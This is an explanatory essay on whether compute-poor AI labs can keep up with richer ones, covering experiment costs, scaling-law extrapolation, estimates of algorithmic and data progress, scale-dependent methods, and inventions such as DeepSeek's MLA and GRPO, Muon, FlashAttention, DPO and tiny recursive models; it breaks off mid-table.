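In a 2025 interview that Sanderson and colleagues quote, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said that researchers try many ideas at small scale, test the promising ones at medium scale, and run larger experiments on those that still look promising before they change the recipe for the final model.

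A hypothetical example shows how a shortage of compute could limit larger tests more than small ones. Suppose a rich lab tests 1,000 ideas at 10¹⁹ FLOP each, the best 100 at 10²¹, and the best 10 of those at 10²³. The rounds take 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, so the last one uses 90 percent of the total. A lab with a tenth of that total compute can still test all 1,000 ideas at small scale, but it then has only enough left for one medium test and one large test.

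The poor lab would see the same small-scale results as the rich one, but it would have to choose the best idea almost immediately. This is a minor handicap if small-scale rankings are reliable. But if the best idea at small scale often fails later, the rich lab has ten chances to find one that works, while the poor lab has only one.

The poor lab has an advantage at this stage because it only needs the method to work on the largest run it can afford, which may be a tenth the size of the leader's. The leader has to check that the method still works at ten times that scale before using it in its main run.

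### When small runs predict large ones

Labs use scaling laws to make small-scale results more reliable. To compare two methods, they train several models of increasing size with each, fit a curve to each method's errors, and extend both curves to the size they care about. This can reveal that a method is better at that size even if it did worse in every small-scale comparison.

For example, suppose the old method follows the Chinchilla formula from the previous section, in which avoidable error is proportional to compute to the power of −0.155. Suppose also that a new method starts out worse, but its error falls slightly faster as compute grows, with an exponent of −0.165.

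| Compute (FLOP) | Avoidable error, old method | Avoidable error, new method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 2.48 | 2.66 | 0.64x |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.74 | 1.82 | 0.74x |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.21 | 1.24 | 0.86x |
| 10²⁰ | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1x |
| 10²⁵ | 0.14 | 0.13 | 2.1x |

A lab that tested the new method only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would reject it. If the lab ran the first three rows, it would see the new method's disadvantage shrinking and could predict that the two methods would perform equally well at about 10²⁰ FLOP. Those six runs take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute for the run at 10²⁵.

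Tom Davidson, who led the work on compute-equivalent gain, used this possibility to challenge the Chicago group. He argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though fewer experiments now come close to the size of the largest runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading lab can now use dozens or hundreds of H100s.

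That answer gives rich labs less of an advantage than it seems to. A hundred H100s running at full speed for a month do about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which costs less than $200,000 at the same 2025 price. A university group might struggle to pay for many tests of that size, but Flapping Airplanes could afford hundreds.

However, a small error in measuring the slope can make a modest advance look valuable, and the error matters more the further the lab extrapolates. If the new method's true exponent in the example were −0.160, with the same result at 10¹⁹ FLOP, its gain at 10²⁵ FLOP would be only 1.35x.

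In the mixture-of-experts experiments, a small test was misleading. On the smaller body of text, adding experts brought diminishing returns beyond about a billion parameters. The researchers guessed that more data would change this, but they had to train on 100 billion words to confirm it. With that much data, performance kept improving up to 68 billion parameters.

A lab can also use a scaling law to predict a model's error correctly and still be wrong about what the model will be able to do. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from runs that used at most a thousandth of its compute. According to one rumor, GPT-4.5 reached a low error in pretraining but disappointed on the tasks people wanted it for. If so, OpenAI's predictions of the error could have been accurate without indicating that the model would disappoint on those tasks.

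### Why labs spend so much on experiments

If discoveries cost this little, it is unclear why leading labs spend so much on research. Denain and Wu's estimate implies that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute in 2024, excluding final training runs, or about 4,500 times what the reported experiments in Barnett's catalogue would cost at 2025 prices.

Some of that money had little to do with discovery, including the part spent on what labs call derisking runs, which Epoch AI describes as preparation for a final run. Epoch AI also cautions that the totals are uncertain because they rest on press reports of OpenAI's projected spending. But no plausible correction would reduce the totals from billions of dollars to a few million.

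One explanation is that labs need this much compute to discover advances. Failed experiments, tests of combinations and confirmation at large scale could easily use hundreds of times as much compute as the successful experiments that reach a paper. Poorer labs' use of compute supports this explanation. Z.ai and MiniMax also put more than three-quarters of their research compute into something other than final training runs, and companies so short of chips have little reason to waste them.

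The other explanation is that a lab with billions of dollars will keep running experiments as long as the next one seems worth its price, even if the most useful ones came early. OpenAI's budget would then reflect how much experimentation is worthwhile to a very rich company, which may be more than the same discoveries required.

Both explanations are probably partly right, and the useful question is how much slower a lab would discover things with less compute. The writer of the reply to Josephson guesses that with the same researchers and a fifth of the compute, algorithmic progress would be about half as fast. If the same relationship holds for larger cuts, a lab with a tenth of the compute would progress about 2.7 times more slowly:

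$$10^{\ln 2/\ln 5} \approx 2.7$$

That is a large handicap, but much smaller than tenfold. Ten such labs with equally good researchers would together make discoveries almost four times as fast as the rich lab if they didn't duplicate each other's work.

The same writer expects compute to matter more once AI systems do the research, because a lab with fewer chips can then run fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments. He guesses that having a fifth of the compute would then make progress about 3.5 times slower. If the same trend holds at a tenth of the compute, progress would be about six times slower, and the ten poor labs together would be only about 1.7 times as fast as the rich one.

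## Whether advances are worth more to those with more compute

In the earlier example of two labs, a new method was assumed to multiply every lab's compute by the same number. Such an advance is *scale-independent*. A *scale-dependent* advance is worth more on larger runs, so a lab with ten times the compute gains more from it than a poorer rival using the same method. If most advances are scale-dependent, publishing them widens the leaders' advantage. Researchers came to suspect this while trying to explain why AI methods seemed to be improving so fast.

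### How fast methods improve

To get their 2024 estimate of threefold progress a year, Ho and colleagues collected test results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which better methods have the same effect as adding parameters and data, and this effect grows by a fixed percentage each year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months (95 percent confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months). Over the nine years from 2014, that amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency.

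Ho and colleagues were wary of that total. They didn't see a gain of even 10,000x anywhere in their data, and they suspected that some methods help only in large models. They also tried formulas in which better methods change how steeply error falls with scale, and these fit nearly as well. So their data couldn't distinguish a steady stream of discoveries from a few discoveries that became more valuable as models grew.

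Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that the formula assumes every lab has equally good methods in any given year. In reality, some labs have better methods than others, and labs choose how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If the labs with the best methods respond by using less data, models trained on little data will perform surprisingly well. The formula will then understate the value of data and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time.

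Controlled experiments suggest that error falls with the amount of data to the power of about 0.37, whereas the 2024 estimate implies a power of only 0.04. Whitfill says that, as a first approximation, the rate of progress could be overstated ninefold. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, a threefold gain each year would become a gain of about 13 percent. But the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and the rate could instead be understated. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 percent a year was estimated at 93 percent when labs with better methods used less data, and at 16.5 percent when they used more.

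Later estimates haven't narrowed the range much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found about 6x with its main method and 10x or 20x with others. It had too little data to check whether the gains depend on scale. In February 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who worked on both studies, gave a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. His guess and the 22,000-fold figure both include gains from better data as well as better algorithms, but only his guess covers training after pretraining.

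Ho also finds such rates suspicious. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10x a year the newer model should be about a million times as efficient. Yet both are transformers, and the differences between them don't look big enough to explain such a large gain.

### Taking the gain apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000x. They began with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a modern model with an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs. They ran these on a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters.

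The largest single gain, 1.87x, came from normalizing the numbers inside the network before each block of calculations instead of after. A simpler form of normalization gave 1.09x. A better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters) gave 1.67x. A newer way of representing word order gave 1.44x, a newer activation function (the formula each neuron applies) gave 1.17x, and changes to the learning-rate schedule gave less than 5 percent.

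These gains don't simply multiply. Multiplying the individual gains from four changes made since 2017 predicts a 3.55x reduction in compute, but a transformer with all four needed only 1.33 times less compute than one with none. (Another way of measuring gives 2.7x.) Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might perform worse there than in the original car because the other parts don't suit it, so testing engines this way would exaggerate how much they had improved.

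The small changes were therefore nowhere near enough. The team next trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million, and fitted a curve to the avoidable error of each design:

$$\text{avoidable error} = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers, so ten times more compute removes about 14 percent of an LSTM's avoidable error and about 19 percent of a transformer's. This difference compounds: by these fits, an LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reduce its avoidable error to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reduce it to 2.5.

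An older transformer without the four later changes had an exponent of 0.089, only slightly different from that of a transformer with them, so Gundlach and colleagues treat those changes as scale-independent. But the difference would grow to a factor of about 1.6 if it persisted while compute increased 100,000-fold.

### A mistake that only big labs paid for

The other scale-dependent advance corrected an error in a rule for dividing training compute between the size of the model and the amount of text it reads. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the rule in 2020. Under it, a developer with ten times more compute should make the model about 5.4 times as big and use about 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model and text should grow at the same rate, or about 3.2-fold each, a result known as the Chinchilla scaling law. Kaplan's team erred partly because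 it experimented on small models and didn't count all of their parameters.

Gundlach and colleagues assume the Chinchilla law is right and calculate how much compute a developer wasted by following Kaplan's rule. Their formula gives almost no waste at 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 10²¹ FLOP, the developer could have achieved the same result with about 1.8 times less compute, and at 10²³ FLOP with about 7 times less.

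A university group could have followed the wrong scaling rule for years without losing much, and it would have had trouble noticing the error. The original experiments behind the Chinchilla law were among the seven most compute-intensive in Barnett's catalogue. The law is the clearest case of an advance that large labs needed most and were best placed to find.

### Most of the gain came from two changes

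To compare their results with the 22,000x, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute | Treated as scale-dependent? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, following Kaplan's rule | 352x | Yes |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | Yes |
| Everything else they included | 2.6x | No |
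| All together | 3,360x | |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the changes together might yield only a 20x gain, which is less than hardware improved in a decade.

These numbers come from the current version of the paper. An earlier version gave a total of 6,930x for 2023. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, still uses an older figure of 21,400x, obtained by extending the curves to 2025.

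The total varies so much between versions because the study relies on extrapolation, its main weakness. The LSTM runs reached only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 352x figure depends on extending a line across another five orders of magnitude, which Ho calls heroic. Making the difference between the two exponents a quarter larger or smaller, while holding the error measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range, so the qualitative finding is more robust than the estimated total.

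The comparison could also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. But the runs used passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers may have a bigger advantage on longer texts.

The benefit of the small changes might depend on scale too. One critic notes that a public project added roughly the same changes to a model with 124 million parameters, about 34 times as big as the one in the ablations, and got a gain of around 10x. Other techniques may have contributed to that gain.

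### What happens to a tenfold gap

Suppose the gain from a new method grows as a power of compute:

$$f(C) = kC^{g}$$

Here C is the compute that the old method needs, k is a constant and g measures how strongly the gain depends on scale. By the definition of the gain, a lab using the new method matches C with a smaller amount N:

$$N = \frac{C}{f(C)} = \frac{C^{1-g}}{k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad C = (kN)^{1/(1-g)}$$

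If one lab has R times as much compute as another and both adopt the method, the ratio between them in old-method terms becomes

$$R^{1/(1-g)}$$

With g = 0.2, a tenfold gap becomes about 18x. The exponents for LSTMs and transformers imply a g of about 0.28, which turns the same tenfold gap into 24x. If the difference between those exponents is a quarter smaller than Gundlach and colleagues measured, the gap becomes 18x, and if it is a quarter larger, the gap becomes 34x.

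When the transformer appeared, the gap between a rich lab and a lab with a tenth of its compute more than doubled, if the gap is measured by how much LSTM compute it would take to match each lab's results. When both labs use transformers, the poor lab still needs ten times its current compute to match the rich one. Its results do fall further behind, though, because its avoidable error is 17 percent higher than the rich lab's with LSTMs and 24 percent higher with transformers.

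In the earlier example, the rich lab has 10 units of compute and the poor lab has 1. Suppose the poor lab finds a method that, on a run of the rich lab's size, does as well as the old method would with 30 times the compute. The table shows how much compute the old method would need to match each lab's results.

| | Poor lab, with the new method | Rich lab, before copying it | Rich lab, after copying it |
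|---|---|---|---|
| Gain is 30x at every scale | 30 | 10 | 300 |
| Gain grows with compute (g = 0.2) | 40 | 10 | 700 |

The poor lab takes the lead in both cases, and its lead is a little larger if the gain depends on scale. Scale-dependence does not shorten the lead either, because once the rich lab has learned the method, it still needs 1 unit of compute, or about nine days of its chips' time, to match the poor lab's model. Scale-dependence does change how far ahead the rich lab is after a full run of its own.

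To regain first place, the poor lab still needs another private advance worth more than 10x over the method both labs now use. Scale-dependence therefore does not change what the lab needs to overtake its rival, but it does make being in second place worse.

Fogelson and colleagues point out that an advance of this sort has the same effect as faster growth in the leader's compute. On measures with a ceiling, the follower therefore still converges with the leader, but later.

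A method that doesn't work below some minimum amount of compute would put the poor lab at a greater disadvantage. A lab with less than the minimum gains nothing from the method, and the power law above no longer applies.

### How much have the core methods improved?

Steven Byrnes draws a different lesson from the same study in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that better learning algorithms, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have probably improved compute efficiency by at most 10x since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He first guessed 3x to 5x and raised the figure after readers objected.

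Byrnes explains the higher estimates with a thought experiment in which everyone switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the size of their models. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold as models got bigger, Ho and colleagues' method would record a further 10x of algorithmic progress by 2025, even though nobody had improved an algorithm since the switch.

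Byrnes also doubts a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that progress was running at about 4x a year. He suspects that some of this is double counting. Suppose a company keeps its chips 60 percent busy, but the figure falls to 40 percent when it buys many more. Its engineers then get it back to 60 percent. The company might call that a 1.5x algorithmic gain, but an outsider would see only more chips, each as busy as before. Byrnes admits that it feels odd to correct Amodei on this, since he has never trained a large language model himself.

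If Byrnes is right, it looks very hard for a compute-poor lab to overtake a rival with ten times its compute by improving the transformer. It would need a private advance as large as everything the field has added to the core algorithm since 2018. That fits his view that a small team could win only by replacing the language model.

He checked his estimate against nanochat, a program by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, for training a small language model cheaply. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Karpathy matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests in three hours on eight H100s, for $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, and Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

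| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Cheaper computation | 6x |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x |
| Software that makes better use of the chips | 2.5x |
| Better training data | 8x |
| All together | 600x |

Byrnes's individual factors are guesses that happen to multiply to the right total, so they show only that his estimate is possible. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's level of error 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the small role Byrnes gives algorithms. But training time also falls when software keeps chips busier, which he counts separately.

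Whichever breakdown is right, nanochat counts against the claim that small developers gain little. GPT-2 was already a transformer, and the Chinchilla correction saves little at that size, so neither of the two big scale-dependent changes can explain the fall in cost. Even excluding the effect of cheaper computation, a developer spending $73 got roughly a hundredfold gain in seven years, or almost 2x a year. Much of that gain probably came from data that anyone can download.

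### Better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better training data. His main example compares two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's older Llama 2. He says their architectures and training methods are practically identical, but Qwen3 is vastly better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's developers trained it on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, chosen to resemble the tasks used to evaluate models.

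Millidge described the evidence in his essay as "theoretically just vibes". As a better test, he proposed training old and new model designs on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains came from.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment much like this. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different pairings of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections ranged from pages linked on Reddit to a carefully filtered selection from the whole web. They scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

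At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a 12.0x gain and the newest recipe a 3.7x gain. Using both gave a gain of about 1.57x a year, or 15x over the six years. Here too, the combined gain is much smaller than the product of the separate gains, which is 44x.

This result contradicts Gundlach and colleagues less directly than it seems to. They started from the LSTM, whereas Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which already used the transformer, the most important change of architecture. Gundlach's team also measured how well a model predicts ordinary text, while Patel and Han measured test scores. Training on a thousand practice exams may make a model far more accurate on exam questions without improving its predictions of web pages. Both results can be true, with the transformer behind most of the gain in prediction since 2012 and data behind most of the gain in test scores since 2019.

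Better data may even be worth less to those with more compute. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to waste, so its developer has to choose the text carefully. A large model can absorb almost everything, and strict filtering leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times, which works worse than using more, lower-quality text. Forethought cites a study which found that not filtering at all is best with enough compute. If so, public improvements in filtering would narrow the gap between rich and poor labs.

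But the leading labs don't rely on public data. They pay doctors, programmers and other experts to write questions and model answers, and they build practice environments such as copies of websites. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related costs. A lab with a tenth of their compute usually can't match that spending either. A better learning algorithm would make up for this shortage of money only if it needed less data.

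Patel and Han also caution that their 3.7x does not capture the full value of better model designs. Many design changes keep large training runs from breaking down, for instance by preventing the updates to a model's parameters from growing out of control. There is little of this to prevent at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so an experiment on small models will miss most of the benefit, which goes to labs that can afford huge runs.

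### Newer advances that favor scale

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks the case for scale-dependence is stronger than Gundlach and colleagues make it. Gundlach's team credited mixture of experts with a constant 2x gain, but Forethought points to two later studies in which the gain grows with compute. Their estimates of its size differ widely, with 7x at 10²² FLOP in one and 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

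Reinforcement learning, the technique behind reasoning models, probably also works better at larger scale, because a weak model that never solves a problem has no success to reinforce. Small models also stop improving at a lower level than large ones. Forethought would be surprised if the gain from reinforcement learning didn't depend on scale, but says nobody has measured how it changes with compute.

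This method works only with a strong enough starting model, but a compute-poor lab doesn't need the compute to train one because it can download a model that somebody else paid to train. The lab can also use distillation, as DeepSeek did with the small Qwen models. The barrier is much higher for a lab that wants to go beyond every existing model.

Scale can also make an advance easier to find. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a clumsy version would now stand out, because it might beat an LSTM by 100x, compared with 1,000x for a good version. A rich lab running large experiments therefore needs less insight to spot such a method. This advantage isn't always decisive, since the real transformer was already clearly better on one machine with eight chips.

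### Why a new method might not follow the pattern

The evidence for scale-dependence comes mainly from two changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, plus some suggestive results on two more. All four date from a period when the leading labs were rapidly increasing their compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that methods may have favored large scale because of this growth. Researchers who expect next year's run to be four times as big look for ideas that will work at that size and drop ideas that help only small models. If compute stopped growing, or if a team with few chips looked for methods that work well with little compute, the next advances might not favor large scale.

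The size of the gain also depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger transformers with mixture of experts, to which they assign a constant 2x gain over ordinary transformers. Measured against LSTMs, the gain from the same series grows by about 63 percent a year. The steep advantage of transformers over LSTMs is therefore almost no help in predicting how an unknown method would compare with transformers. The new method's g could be large, zero or negative, and if it were negative, the method would be worth most to the labs with the least compute.

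Byrnes expects the successor to language models to learn without a huge collection of human text, so the leaders' spending on data would lose much of its value. It would also need very little compute to go from random settings to human-level ability, so a small team could run full-scale tests repeatedly. If a run small enough for that team already outperformed every existing model, it would matter less whether the method became even better at 10²⁵ FLOP.

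If he is also right that language models have permanent weaknesses, then no amount of compute would be enough for the old method to do some tasks, and the gain on those tasks would have no finite value. The rich lab's tenfold compute advantage would not help with them until the lab learned the new method. It could then train with that method using ten times the small team's compute, and if the method kept improving with scale, as Sutton's history of AI suggests a good one would, the small team would be behind again.

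## What compute-poor teams have invented, and who benefited

Small teams have invented several methods that larger developers later adopted. The history of these methods is a partial test of the idea that rich labs simply adopt a poor lab's advance and pull ahead again.

### DeepSeek's methods

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) in its V2 model in May 2024. Like Shazeer's multi-query attention, it reduces the stored information that a transformer has to reload for each new token. MLA compresses the information for all the attention heads into one short list of numbers, which the model learns to expand when needed, whereas multi-query attention makes the heads share one copy.

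Each layer of DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token. A standard design with the same attention heads would store 32,768, or 57 times as many. DeepSeek also reported slightly better quality than with standard attention, whereas Shazeer's design had slightly reduced it.

DeepSeek's other well-known method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), dates from early 2024 and makes reinforcement learning cheaper. The usual method trains a second network, often as big as the model itself, to predict how well the model will do on each question. An answer then earns credit only for beating the prediction. GRPO drops the second network. The model answers each question several times, and the credit for answer i depends on how its reward r_i compares with the rewards of the whole group:

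$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each correct answer gets a credit of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the answers with positive credit more likely. In DeepSeek's first test, a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on the MATH benchmark. That gain measures the benefit of reinforcement learning, not how much GRPO improved on the older method.

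DeepSeek published both methods, and other Chinese companies quickly adopted them. Moonshot built its Kimi K2 model with MLA, and Alibaba used GRPO to train Qwen3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose enough about their models for outsiders to know whether they use either method.

### How cheap R1 was

Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of its figure for o1. The R1 figure is easy to check. Its base model, V3, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule gives

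$$6 \times 37\times10^{9} \times 14.8\times10^{12} \approx 3.3\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The o1 figure is much less certain. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its GPT-4o model and used relatively little compute for the training that followed.

Even if the ratio was 10, DeepSeek's own inventions explain only part of it. V3 came out about seven months after GPT-4o, and methods improved across the field in that time. If they improved threefold a year, that progress accounts for a factor of about 1.9 and leaves a factor of roughly 5. If they improved tenfold a year, it leaves about 2.6. DeepSeek also knew from o1 that reasoning models worked, and R1 matched o1 only on some benchmarks.

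The famous $5.6 million price is more misleading. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the 2.8 million chip-hours used to train V3 by a rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek acknowledged in its V3 report that this figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1.

If V3's run took about the same share of research compute as final runs did at Z.ai and MiniMax, DeepSeek spent roughly $25 million to $45 million on research compute. That would have been less than 1 percent of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

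Another Chinese company, 01.AI, put the training cost of its Yi-Lightning model at $3 million, compared with an estimated $80 million to $100 million for GPT-4. *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) reports both figures and says Yi-Lightning was tied for seventh place in a ranking by users in December 2024. By then GPT-4 was nearly two years old, so the difference in cost also reflects what the field as a whole had learned since.

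### Where DeepSeek stands now

DeepSeek has stayed close to the leaders without passing them. By DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro was about as capable in April 2026 as American models released two months earlier. CAISI estimated the gap at eight months, based partly on tests that weren't public. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on a published mathematics contest, but on CAISI's private software test V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

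In October 2026, the newer V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. More than five months earlier, GPT-5.5 had scored 79 percent in CAISI's tests, although the two organizations average results differently. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 95.8 percent in November.

If DeepSeek's methods still gave it a large private advantage, its models should be much cheaper to use than American models of similar ability. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. Prices include profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to efficiency, but these give no sign that DeepSeek gets several times as much from each chip as OpenAI does.

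### Muon and the race to train a small model

DeepSeek has also borrowed from people with far less compute. It trained V4 with Muon, an optimizer that came out of a public contest.

Andrej Karpathy released nanoGPT, a simple program for training a small language model, and other programmers turned it into a race to train a model with about 124 million parameters to a fixed level of error on eight H100s. The record was 45 minutes in May 2024. Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026) gives the latest record as 1.23 minutes. At about $3 per chip-hour, the cost of a run has fallen from $18 to around 50 cents.

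Keller Jordan and six colleagues published the Muon optimizer in 2024. According to a results list in PyPI's *Muon optimizer*, it made the record 1.35 times faster. Muon replaced Adam, the standard optimizer for over a decade, in the model's inner layers.

Most of a model's parameters sit in matrices, which are grids of numbers that transform one list of numbers into another. Adam treats a matrix as one long list and adjusts every number separately. Muon starts from a running average M of the recent gradients, which point toward lower error, and splits it into directions and sizes:

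$$M = U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \text{update} \propto UV^{\mathsf T}$$

U and V contain the directions, and Σ contains a size σ for each. A few sizes tend to be much larger than the rest, and their directions would dominate the update. Muon makes all the sizes equal, so the model also learns in directions where its weights would otherwise hardly change.

Calculating the split exactly is slow on a graphics chip. Muon approximates it by applying a polynomial several times, which pushes each size toward 1 using only matrix multiplication:

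$$\sigma \leftarrow a\sigma + b\sigma^3 + c\sigma^5$$

Jordan's team used the same values of a, b and c in every repetition. Mathematicians at the Flatiron Institute and New York University then worked out the best values for each repetition and called their method Polar Express. The Simons Foundation reports that the leading contest entries use it, and one of the method's inventors says Microsoft Research does too.

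Estimates of how much Muon helps larger models vary. Moonshot's researchers found it about twice as efficient as Adam, a result that *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) cites. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens than AdamW, the usual version of Adam, on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned older optimizers more carefully before comparing them with new ones. The speedup from Muon and similar optimizers fell from 1.4x for models with 100 million parameters to 1.1x for models with 1.2 billion. If training data grows in proportion to model size, the larger models need about 144 times as much compute. This implies that g, the exponent relating speedup to compute, is about −0.05. At that rate, a method shared by everyone would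 shrink a tenfold gap in compute to about a ninefold gap in effective compute.

The same trend would eliminate the gain after another sevenfold increase in compute. That is hard to reconcile with the companies' decisions to use Muon for models far larger than those Ma tested. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 as trained with Muon, and PyTorch adds Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking.

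The comparison also depends on what a developer is short of. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired tests when both used the same data. When the two had equal training time, AdamW did better on language models because Muon's extra calculations took up more than half of that time. A faster implementation would narrow that gap.

Muon took little compute to discover. One run at the original 45-minute pace takes at most about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Showing that it worked at a useful scale took much more. *MuonAll* (2025) describes how Moonshot adapted it and trained Moonlight, a model that uses 3 billion parameters per token, on 5.7 trillion tokens. That training run took about 10²³ FLOP, or 5,000 times as much as the 45-minute run.

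Jordan, who invented the Muon optimizer, now works at OpenAI, so the company almost certainly knows about the method, but it doesn't publish which optimizers it uses. The companies that have publicly adopted Muon are mostly Chinese labs with less compute, but that doesn't show that Muon helped them more than it helped OpenAI.

### Two inventions from Stanford

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues released in 2022, speeds up attention without changing its result. Standard programs calculated a large table of how strongly each token relates to every other and repeatedly moved it in and out of the chip's main memory. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough to fit in the chip's fastest memory and never stores the full table. Dao's team reported training GPT-2 up to three times as fast as a widely used program and beating the training speed record for another language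 model by 15 percent.

Based on Barnett's estimate of the compute, the original experiments would cost less than $1,000 at 2025 prices. FlashAttention showed almost no compute-equivalent gain in the Chicago tests because it does about the same arithmetic as standard attention and saves time by keeping chips busier. The saving is larger for developers who train on long documents, because the table of attention scores grows with the square of the text's length.

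Direct preference optimization (DPO), from a Stanford team, followed in 2023. Labs had been training chatbots on human preferences in two stages. They first trained a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give answers that model scored highly. The Stanford team showed mathematically that one stage was enough. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and uses a frozen copy of the original chatbot to limit how far the new one drifts from it.

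The team's DPO experiments used models with at most about 6 billion parameters. Less than a year later, Meta, which had vastly more compute than any university, used DPO for Llama 3. The method mainly made training simpler, since developers no longer had to train a separate reward model or manage an often unstable reinforcement learning system. That helps a small team with few engineers, but it doesn't give them a more capable model than Meta's.

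### Tiny models on ARC-AGI

The inventions so far have reduced the compute that standard language models need. Tiny recursive models seem closer to what a team hoping to replace language models would want, because they beat some large models with almost no compute.

They became known for their results on ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles fairly easy.

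In June 2025, Sapient, a Singapore company, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It had 27 million parameters and two connected networks, one fast and one slow, a design Sapient justified by analogy with the brain. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced the two networks with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters, called the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM).

TRM keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes. It updates the notes six times, uses them to revise the draft, and runs this cycle three times before its output is compared with the right answer during training. It can then repeat the whole process with its latest draft and notes, up to 16 times in all. This repetition lets a small network do a long calculation. On a set of hard Sudokus, the two-layer version got 87.4 percent right, while a four-layer version got only 79.5 percent. Jolicoeur-Martineau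 suspects that the bigger network memorized its few training examples.

The ARC-AGI experiments took about three days on four H100s, which would cost roughly $900 at $3 per chip-hour.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 2025 | 40.3% | 5.0% |
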